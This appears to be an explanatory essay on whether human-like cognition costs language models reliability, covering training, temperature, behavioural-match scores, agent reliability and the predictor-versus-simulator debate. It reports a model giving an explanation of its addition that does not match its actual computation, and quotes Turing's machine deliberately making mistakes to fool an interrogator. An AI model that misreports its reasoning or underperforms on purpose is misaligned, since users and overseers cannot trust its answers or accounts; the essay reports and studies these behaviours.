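# Whether human-like cognition costs language models reliability

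## What "human-like" and "reliable" mean, and how each is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them in two broad phases, first on an enormous body of text written mostly by people, and then on tasks where the aim is a correct and useful answer. The first phase rewards a model for predicting human writing, including its slips, misconceptions and rules of thumb that sometimes fail, but a person who asks about a dosage or a tax rule wants the right answer. This raises the question of whether thinking and erring like a person makes a model worse at its tasks, better at them, or neither.

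Whether human-like cognition makes language models less reliable depends on what "human-like" and "reliable" mean. "Human-like" can describe a model's answers or its reasoning. A model can reach the same answers as people through quite different steps, or reason in steps a person would recognise without making any of a person's mistakes. "Reliable" is also ambiguous. A model that gets nine tasks in ten right may fail on the same task every time or on a different one each time, and the difference matters to anyone who depends on it.

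### How a language model is made

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In pretraining, the developers compare such probabilities with the word that really follows, at every position in the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word:

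loss = −log p(actual next word)

If the next word is "all", the loss is 0.82 (with natural logarithms); if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the average loss. Nobody marks the text as true or false. The target is whatever the writer put next, so learning to predict a misconception that enough writers repeat reduces the loss just as learning to predict a fact does. This phase produces a base model.

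Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. In instruction tuning, developers teach the model to follow requests by training it on example requests and suitable responses, with the same next-word loss. Often they then have people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and train the model to make the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable.

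In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes an answer, a fixed program checks it (for example, by matching a number or running code against its tests), and training makes passing answers more probable. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the method as replacing the learned model that scores answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a rule-based checker. The model isn't trained to reproduce human-written text, so training can favour steps that no person ever wrote down.

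In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of this process for one family of models. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, and then a stage of long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. One of the resulting models, Olmo 3 Think, writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate text before its final answer. The team included instructions and reasoning traces in the middle stage of base training to prepare the model for post-training. This complicates the view of a base model as a pure imitator of people, and makes the line between base and post-trained models less clear than the names suggest.

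### Sampling and temperature

What the network produces is a list of probabilities. To get text from it, software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Most systems let the operator reshape the probabilities first with a setting called temperature, here τ. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) writes the rule directly on the probabilities:

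new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

A temperature (τ) of 1 leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words in the example have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the words. As the temperature approaches zero, the model chooses its most probable word every time.

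Temperature affects any comparison between a model and people. If 60% of people choose an option and a model gives that option a probability of 0.6, the model's answers at temperature 1 reproduce the human split. Near temperature zero, the model picks that option on every run, and an experimenter who tested only that setting would conclude that it lacks human variety.

### Four senses of "human-like"

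Researchers who want to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents usually call a model human-like if its answers, right and wrong, fall in the same proportions as people's. This is the broadest form of behavioural match.

A narrower sense of "human-like" is making the same errors as people, and this sense bears most directly on reliability. Some of these errors are cognitive biases, which *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defines, with reference to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, as systematic deviations from norms of rationality in human judgment. Models' errors can resemble people's on broad measures but differ in detail. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tasks with published human results for comparison, shows that a model can respond to a change of conditions in the same direction as people and still make different errors. *Simulating Human Memory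 with Language Models* (2026) tested models on digit span, the task of repeating a list of digits. Under a prompt that made the models' overall scores more human-like, 87% of their wrong answers still had the right number of digits, compared with 55% for people. The models typically reproduced the whole list with one or two digits wrong in the middle, a pattern unusual in humans. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), models' errors fell into broad categories in roughly human proportions, but the order effects that people show were weaker and less consistent in models.

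A model's process is human-like if the steps or internal workings that lead to its answer resemble a person's, whatever the answer is. A model can also be human-like only in style, meaning that it sounds like a person. Style is the weakest evidence of the other kinds of resemblance. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites a series of experiments in which readers told AI-written text from human text at close to chance. Readers in such experiments rely on cues like first-person pronouns and mentions of personal experience, which a model can produce as easily as a person can.

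Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows that a model can give a human-like answer and explanation without computing the answer as a person would. Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reverse-engineered three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, which they appear to manipulate using what the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. These unfamiliar methods did not stop the models in either study from adding correctly.

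### Two scores for behavioural match

In an invented example, a question has three options: the right answer, a tempting wrong answer and another wrong answer. Of the people who answer it, 30% choose the right answer, 60% the tempting one and 10% the other. P denotes these shares, and Q denotes a model's probabilities for the same options.

Negative log-likelihood takes people's answers one at a time, looks up the probability that the model gave to each, and averages the penalties over all N answers:

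NLL = −(1/N) Σ log Q(answer that the person gave)

Total variation distance compares the two sets of shares as wholes:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(option) − Q(option)|

It runs from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for no overlap. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, turn it into a score on which 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than spreading the probability evenly over the options:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, even spread))

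A hypothetical Model A gives the three options probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Its negative log-likelihood is −(0.3 ln 0.40 + 0.6 ln 0.50 + 0.1 ln 0.10) = 0.92. Its distance from the human shares is ½(0.10 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.10. An even spread across the options is 0.267 from the human shares, so Model A's S is 62.5. The table also includes Model A at a lower temperature and a Model B that is usually right.

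| | Right | Tempting | Other | NLL | TVD | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 100 |
| Model A, temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 62.5 |
| Model A, temperature 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 69.6 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.94 | 0.60 | −125 |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0 |

Even a perfect copy of the population scores 0.90 on negative log-likelihood, because people disagree and no fixed set of probabilities can foresee each of them. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Halving Model A's temperature brings it closer to people by total variation distance and takes it further away by negative log-likelihood. The reason is the third option, which one person in ten chose and to which the cooler model gives only 0.02; the logarithm punishes that heavily. Model B is right nine times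 in ten and comes last on both measures, since neither gives any credit for being right. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down on a question where people split evenly.)

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) applies negative log-likelihood to Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one sample transcript, a participant must press one key if a word exists in English and another if it does not. The participant pressed the "does not exist" key for "seaplane", so a model that gave most of its probability to the correct key would score worse on that response.

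### Predicting an error and making it

Neither score shows whether a model would make the error itself. Hu and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters from base models, but they ask instruction-tuned models for percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, because this brought those models closer to the human data. These stated percentages are a forecast about other people. Model B could forecast the split in the example perfectly, score 100, and still choose the right option nine times in ten when a user asks it the question directly. Its ability to predict human errors doesn't make it less accurate, as making those errors by default in reply to ordinary requests would.

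The Psych-201 measure is also closer to forecasting than to answering, because the model predicts each of a person's choices from the record of their earlier ones. A model that does this well may still behave implausibly when it has to produce a whole session on its own.

Instructions can change whether a model behaves rationally or shows human biases. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models reproduced human biases when prompted to act like humans, although other recent work had suggested that models may behave more rationally than people. But with a general instruction to act human, the models mostly failed to reproduce how mental load changes these biases in people. This would be expected if the models had learned what the biases look like without having the cognitive limits that produce them, but other explanations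 are possible.

Laubrock found a related gap between what a model represents and what it answers. He gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each. Simple classifiers he trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference on average. On a different task, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training repaired poor answers from several base models whose internal activity already distinguished true from false. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, and post-training can make the answers a model gives by default better or worse.

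### Why similar answers do not prove similar workings

The 2023 essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues that a system can predict a process well without resembling it inside. For example, a programmer can work out what a short Python program will print, but does not do it by executing machine code as a Python interpreter does. The essay also argues that, because there are many ways to arrive at a wrong answer, two systems of similar skill at a task may make similar-looking errors for unrelated reasons. Some of the tasks also have no clear right answer. In one example, a variable is set to 3, the interpreter prints 4, and the model has to predict what the interpreter will print next. A person's prediction might match the model's without telling us much about either.

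One commenter objected that the essay had compared language models with the wrong kind of human judgment, because asking a person for explicit probabilities forces them to stop and build a model of the situation. The commenter thought it fairer to compare a language model with many experienced programmers making snap judgments, and said it does "the same sort of thing" as they do, often far better. To test this, the commenter proposed training a person and an untrained network on the same artificial sequence and seeing whether the same parts of the continuation surprise both. This is a good test because it removes human text from the experiment. A network that has read billions of human sentences may share human errors merely because they were in its training data.

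Another commenter listed over a dozen studies that found parallels between language models and activity in the human brain. The essay's author replied that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, not human thought as a whole, and that comparing errors would not be convincing without examining the mechanisms behind them. The addition studies support this last point, since one can't tell from the answer "95" how the model found it.

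Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on human choices. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* grants that the model predicted responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, but objects that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

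Errors that models share with people still have some value as evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* takes them as a sign that the two use heuristics that are at least functionally similar, a weaker and more plausible claim than that they work identically. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls*, argue that for predicting people, it is enough that a model's pattern of performance matches theirs, provided the link between the model's measure and the human one is sound. Finding out whether a human-like process helps or harms a model, however, requires evidence about the process itself.

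### What counts as reliable

Accuracy, the share of tasks that a model gets right, is the most familiar part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew four more from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measured these in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, which browse the web, run code or change records to finish a task. The study used two benchmarks, one with 165 general-assistant tasks and the other with 26 simulated airline-service tasks.

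To measure consistency, the team ran each task five times and averaged (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the score means little without accuracy beside it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter measure that requires success on all k attempts. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

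Robustness to rewording is the accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts failure. Its two components are calibration (whether, for example, tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures). An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which ones to check. Safety here means how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm results. The team kept it out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

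Over the two years of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, well behind the gains in accuracy. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones on it. Sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination improved on the airline tasks and not on the general ones. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their accuracy had also risen faster than their reliability. The study used two benchmarks with one software setup for each, so its findings may not hold for other agents or tasks. Random sampling does not fully explain the inconsistency. The team set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, which excluded the reasoning models, and repeated runs still differed because of rounding in the arithmetic and changing loads on the servers.

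Sampling at a higher temperature also adds variation. A model that reproduces human disagreement by sampling from it will give the same user different answers on different days, so behavioural match and consistency conflict mathematically. Model A in the table, which stays close to the human split at temperature 1, is right on 40% of runs and has a consistency of 0.04 on that question, compared with 0.64 for Model B.

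## Why copying human shortcuts could cost accuracy

Copying people could make a model's answers less accurate as well as less consistent. If people make systematic errors, and a model that copies them faithfully errs as often as they do, then copying them more closely makes the model less useful to someone who wants correct answers.

The argument depends heavily on people's errors being systematic. If their mistakes were random, the most common answer to a question would usually still be right, and a model could find it by copying what most people say. Systematic errors lean the same way, so the most common answer can be wrong. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) mentions several of the dozens of such errors that psychologists have reported. In anchoring, a person's numerical estimate stays too close to their first guess. In base-rate neglect, a person judging a particular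 case ignores how common such cases are.

All three premises have exceptions. Researchers dispute whether some reported biases are errors, because participants may have had different goals from the ones the experimenter assumed. Models trained on human output don't always copy it faithfully, and under some conditions they can outperform the people they learned from. And some users want to know what people would do rather than what is true.

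### What a faithful copy costs

Suppose that a question has two options and that 60% of people choose the wrong one. A model that copies these shares and samples its answers is right 40% of the time. Its expected negative log-likelihood, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is the lowest that any fixed set of probabilities can reach on this question:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6) = 0.67

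Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. It is far more useful to someone who wants the answer, but as a predictor of people it scores about four times worse:

−(0.4 ln 0.99 + 0.6 ln 0.01) = 2.77

The conflict almost disappears on an easy question that 95% of people get right. The copy scores 0.20 and the accurate model 0.24. These scores are close because the accurate model gives the same answer as most people.

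| Share of people who are right | Accuracy of the copy | NLL of the copy | NLL of the 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.67 | 2.77 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The size of the conflict on a whole test therefore depends on which questions are in it. If a test has nine easy questions for every one that most people get wrong, the copy is right 89.5% of the time and the accurate model 99%. The one tricky question in ten accounts for about 85% of the gap between their negative log-likelihoods. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) point out in *Homo Heuristicus* that psychologists designed nearly every experiment in the best-known line of research on biases to show people violating some standard of rationality. A test built from such experiments will make the conflict look larger than it is in ordinary use.

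Much of the accurate model's penalty on the tricky question comes from its confidence. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 has a loss of 0.70, only slightly worse than the copy's 0.67. If the software always takes the most probable answer instead of sampling, this model always gets the question right, while the copy always gets it wrong. A model can therefore stay very close to the human shares and still answer correctly. But training on imitation alone won't make the model favor the right answer, because the loss is lowest when its probabilities match the human shares.

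Some questions have no right answer, such as which of two songs a person would rather hear. A model's answers to them can't be judged for accuracy, and the share of people who prefer each song is either exactly what the user wants to know or of no interest. Even when a question has a right answer, a user may want the one people would give. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave language models the tasks from nine published experiments in operations management. In one of them, participants decide how much stock to order before they know the demand. People order less than the optimal amount of high-profit products and more than the optimal amount of low-profit ones. A shopkeeper asking a model for advice wants the optimal amount, but a researcher simulating shopkeepers wants the model to reproduce the human error. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5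 to DeepSeek-V3, reproduced most of the original effects, but the spread of their answers often differed from the human spread, so the researcher would still get an imperfect simulation.

### Turing's deliberate mistakes

The idea that a machine might need to make errors to pass for a person goes back to the best-known test of machine intelligence, the imitation game that Turing proposed in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing considered the objection that a few arithmetic problems would expose the machine through its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator." In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957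 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621, which is 100 too low.

Turing added that a mechanical fault would probably reveal the machine, because it would cause the wrong sort of mistake. Similarly, the models in the digit-span experiment made different kinds of errors from people, even when their overall scores looked more human. Turing's machine would calculate correctly unless someone programmed it to err, whereas a base model learns human errors from its training text. In both cases, a test of human likeness favours mistakes that users who need correct answers would not want.

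### Human limits and machine limits

Another argument against copying human shortcuts is that people use them because of limits that machines don't share. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to three such limits: people have little time to learn, they have one brain with fixed processing power, and they can't copy the contents of one brain into another. A person gathers less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime. GPT-3, an early large language model, trained on about 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Developers can also give a machine more processors and copy what it has learned directly to another machine.

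Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to show how such limits shape a solution. The shortest solution from any starting position takes at most 20 moves, but a machine needs a gigantic lookup table to store all of these solutions. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, and the method fits in a short booklet. This method is better for a person, but a machine that already has the table would make about 30 unnecessary moves by copying it.

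Lieder and Griffiths turn this idea into a calculation. Their resource-rational analysis treats a mental shortcut as the best use of limited time and mental effort. In simplified form, the best method h is the one that maximises

E[value of the result of h] − E[cost of running h]

where E means the expected, or average, amount. The cost covers the time and effort that the person could have spent on something else. As an invented example, take a quick rule that is right 80% of the time and needs one second, and a careful method that is right 95% of the time and needs 20 seconds. A right answer is worth 1 point. If each second costs 0.01 points, the quick rule is worth 0.79 and the careful method 0.75, so a sensible person uses the quick rule and accepts the extra errors. If each second costs only 0.001 points, the careful method is worth 0.93 and the quick rule 0.80. The question is the same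 in both cases, but the better method is different.

On this account, some well-known biases result from a worthwhile trade-off between accuracy and effort. When people adjust an estimate away from their first guess, they may stop at about the point where the added accuracy would no longer be worth the effort, which leaves the estimate anchored to that guess.

Probability matching is another example. If the first of two options is correct on 70% of tries and the second on 30%, people tend to choose the first about 70% of the time. This makes them right on 58% of tries, while always choosing the first would make them right on 70%. Lieder and Griffiths cite a derivation by Vul and colleagues in which a person decides by imagining how the choice might turn out. Deciding after a single imagined outcome amounts to probability matching, and it is the best policy when acting takes at most three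 times as long as imagining the outcome. Imagining more outcomes is better when more is at stake. A language model that samples one answer at temperature 1 also matches probabilities, but its operator can lower the temperature without adding computation.

If shortcuts are adaptations to human limits, then a model that copies the resulting answers gets the errors without the savings. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for a token whether the token is right or wrong, so a tempting wrong answer is no cheaper to write than a right answer of the same length. (Working out the right answer may still take more tokens, and those do cost something.)

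The evidence that human shortcuts are well adapted is mixed. In one line of work on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible tradeoff between the quality of a decision and the time it took, but matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. In some perceptual tasks, people gather too much information before deciding. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Their method also lets researchers revise the assumed limits when a prediction fails, which makes a good fit easier to reach. But doubts about the theory don't strengthen the case for copying human shortcuts, because if those shortcuts are poorly suited even to human limits, a machine has still less to gain from them.

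### When ignoring information predicts better

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that shortcuts don't always give up accuracy to save effort, and that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones even when gathering information and computing take no effort. If they are right, a machine with unlimited resources would sometimes do better with a shortcut too.

The main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things is larger, such as which of two cities has more people. The rule goes through clues in order of how often each one points to the right answer. It stops at the first clue on which the two cities differ, such as whether the city has a football team in the top league, and picks the city that clue points to. Averaged over 20 sets of data, take-the-best used 2.4 clues per judgement, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues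 together, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. In a later analysis of the city task, take-the-best also predicted better than more complex machine-learning methods, including decision trees, at every size of training sample.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

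If the same method is trained on many different samples of data, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is randomness in the data that no method can predict. A method that ignores information usually has more bias, but it can have much less variance, because it has fewer ways to fit patterns that appear in one sample by chance.

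In an invented example, a simple rule has a bias of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so its error is 1.5, leaving aside noise. A flexible method with no bias and a variance of 4 has an error of 4, so the simple rule is more accurate. With ten times as much data, each variance falls to about a tenth. The simple rule's error is then 1.05 and the flexible method's is 0.4, so the flexible method is more accurate. In a similar example, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to 30 noisy points from a cubic curve. A quadratic predicted better on average than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the latter can take the shape of a cubic.

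"Bias" in this formula differs from cognitive bias. The formula shows that a method can gain accuracy by leaving things out, but not that anchoring or base-rate neglect improves anyone's judgement. The noise term also means that some errors are unavoidable. Turing similarly wrote that a machine that generalises from experience will sometimes reach false conclusions even if it is working perfectly. A model can therefore give a wrong answer without having copied a human failing.

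Whether a shortcut does better than a more complex method also depends on where it is used. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a variant that allows for overlap between clues. Take-the-best did better in one artificial environment and worse in another. Another simple rule, counting all clues equally, tends to work when the outcome is hard to predict, the clues overlap, and there are ten or fewer known cases for each clue.

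These conditions are less common for a language model than for a person. On subjects that are well covered in its training data, a model has seen so many examples that ignoring information to reduce variance helps less. But a model that has to infer a pattern from three examples in a prompt has very little data, just as a person would. Strong assumptions help in such cases, and in two others Griffiths mentions where machines must learn from little data: software that adapts to a new user, and sciences with scarce data, such as cosmology.

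The defence of shortcuts therefore supports using simple methods, but it is a weak argument for imitating people. Take-the-best is worth using where it predicts well, whether or not people use it, and machine learning has its own methods that accept some bias to reduce variance. A model that copies human answers also copies the wrong answers people give when a shortcut fails.

### Fast and slow answers in practice

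Language models also have limited computation. Every token takes time and money, so the same trade-off between the value of computation and the resources it uses applies to them, though the resources differ. Researchers often discuss this using two terms popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: System 1 for fast, intuitive judgement and System 2 for slow, deliberate reasoning.

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained some small models to prefer intuitive answers and others to prefer deliberate ones. They built a set of 2,000 questions around ten human heuristics, with one answer of each kind per question. For example, one question is whether a fasting diet is effective. The intuitive answer is that it obviously is, because celebrities who follow it are in great shape, while the deliberate answer calls for scientific evidence. An expert wrote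 the first examples, GPT-4o produced the rest, and the expert reviewed and corrected about a fifth of them. The two kinds of answer had nearly equal average lengths, so a model could not just learn to prefer longer text. The team then tested all the models on ten existing benchmarks.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct under one of the two training algorithms that the team used.

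| Benchmark | Intuitive | Original model | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction problems (AddSub) | 80.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| Single-equation problems (SingleEq) | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 72.8% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Multi-step commonsense questions (StrategyQA) | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

Deliberate training improved arithmetic performance by a lot on some benchmarks and by about a point on others. Intuitive training improved performance on commonsense questions by 0.2 to 1.4 points across the two algorithms, gains small enough that they may be due to chance. The deliberate model dropped nearly seven points on StrategyQA under one algorithm but only 0.2 points under the other, so the larger drop may have more to do with the training method than with deliberation. When the team mixed the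 two kinds of answer in different proportions, accuracy changed smoothly from one extreme to the other.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing human shortcuts, because the intuitive answers follow known human heuristics. But GPT-4o wrote most of those answers, so the models learned from another model's imitation of human thinking. The deliberate models also wrote more text when they gave their final answers, and this extra computation may explain part of their advantage.

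Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models, including recent ones, in *System1-Arena*, but used "System 1" in a different sense. Their System 1 models, called decision models here, return a probability for each option after a single pass through the network, without writing any reasoning. Their design doesn't make them think like people, so the results concern how much computation a decision needs, not how human it is.

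On 87 tasks that involved judging an input, the two best decision models were right 73.0% and 72.6% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, a fast general-purpose model, scored 71.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored 81.1% but cost about 70 times as much as Luna. The benefit varied with the type of task.

| Type of task | Best decision model | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 77.0% | 78.8% |
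| Dialogue | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 81.9% | 91.6% |
| Structured data | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Code | 68.9% | 82.0% |
| Forecasting | 48.3% | 61.6% |

A quick answer is nearly as good as a reasoned one for choosing a relevant document, and far cheaper, but it is much less accurate for code or forecasting. These gaps don't measure the effect of reasoning alone, since Claude Opus 5.5 differs from the decision models in other ways.

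Chen and colleagues isolated that effect better by varying how much four open models could reason. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, all four were more accurate than with no reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. With a limit of 128 tokens, some were less accurate than with no reasoning. DiffusionGemma fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, perhaps because the limit cut its reasoning short.

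Reasoning also made Qwen3.8-27B more confident than its accuracy justified. Its average confidence in the option it chose rose 16 points, from 81.4% to 97.4%, while its accuracy rose about five points. Its Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the stated probabilities and is better when lower, worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. With reasoning, the model's stated confidence was a poorer guide to which answers to check.

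## How a model trained on human output can outperform the humans

A model trained on human text can become more accurate than the people who wrote it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) asks whether human performance is a ceiling for AI systems that learn by imitation or a level that they will overtake. A model that copies people's answers faithfully is right only as often as they are, and a short proof shows where the ceiling for exact imitation lies under certain assumptions. But predicting people can require abilities that those people lack, and an operator can also draw answers from a model's predictions in a way that makes it outperform everyone it learned from.

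### Predicting people and being one of them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting what people write is harder than being one of those people. He gave the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The writer can pick two primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the next number, and factoring is far harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to manage this for large primes. He used the example to argue that the training loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached the writer's level.

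Ordinary text also requires predictions of this kind. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental findings that the scientists themselves may not have foreseen. An essayist may spend hours on a paragraph, while the model has to predict each word of it in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to mistakes. Someone who knew a friend well enough to predict the friend's mistakes could imitate them without being equally error-prone. He concluded that it would be surprising if models thought the way people do, because their task is different and harder. His claim is about how models think, and it is compatible with their behaving very much like people. The If Anyone Builds It piece *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* similarly argues that predicting a great many people requires different machinery from being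 any one of them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he too expected models to think in very unhuman ways and eventually to become much smarter than people. But he thought the loss function didn't settle an important question: whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. Suppose a user wants to know how a news story will turn out. The model could predict the outcome directly, from everything it has absorbed about the world. It could also predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step, and take the forecast from the end of that text. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from human steps it has copied, and those steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano saw advantages in each method. Models have a lot of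 tacit knowledge that people lack, but he thought imitating human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

He also doubted that we can infer much about a model from the difficulty of its task. In his analogy, someone playing rock paper scissors sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can win a third of the games just by guessing. Predicting text also has no upper limit of difficulty, and real models are far from perfect at it.

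Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that people face an open-ended prediction task too. Brains work partly to reduce their errors in predicting sensory input, and that task has no natural end. A friend of his analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, so the friend's brain had to model the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* develops the parallel by matching a language model's training loss to the prediction error that brains reduce according to "predictive processing" theories. If Kulveit is right, a hard prediction task doesn't necessarily make a model think unlike a human. Models and people differ in the data they predict, their architecture and the limits on their computation, and these differences could make a model's thinking more or less human-like.

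Kulveit's division of human errors into systematic and random ones bears more directly on reliability. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to run the process that led to it, while random slips can be predicted only as probabilities. A model with limited computation might then learn something like the human shortcut behind a bias and treat slips as noise. Yudkowsky's actor would need a second, better process alongside the shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths for addition, which shows that a model can reach ordinary answers in an unhuman way. This doesn't decide between the two accounts, because adding two numbers has no well-known human bias.

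### Simulators and the characters they write

Yudkowsky's post ends by rejecting the word "simulators" as well as "imitators". The pseudonymous writer janus had proposed "simulators" about seven months earlier, in *Simulators* (2022), as a name for models trained only to predict. On this view, a base model is like the laws of physics in that it is a rule that moves a scene forward, and the people in the scene, which the essay calls simulacra, are separate from the rule. The same model can continue a physicist's speech or a crank's rant, and a better model can still produce characters who aren't clever.

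Janus and Yudkowsky agree that a model can be more capable than any person whose text it predicts, but Yudkowsky focuses on the abilities that prediction requires, while janus focuses on which character the text implies. The training objective makes a base model realistic rather than correct, and a realistic answer is sometimes wrong. *Simulators* quotes a Reddit user who got the correct answer after telling the AI to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that the model was at first completing a text about a question, and then, after the new prompt, a text about a very clever AI answering it. This is one user's anecdote, but it illustrates how a base model could give a worse answer than it is capable of because the prompt suggests an ordinary speaker.

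A user can also prompt a model for success directly. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that some texts give the outcome before the events. If a model learns from chess records that name the winner before the moves, a user can start a record by stating that White wins and have the model supply White's moves. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor would reach superhuman play this way. *Simulators* gives the Decision Transformer as a working example. It learned from random behaviour and could still match the best results of its kind.

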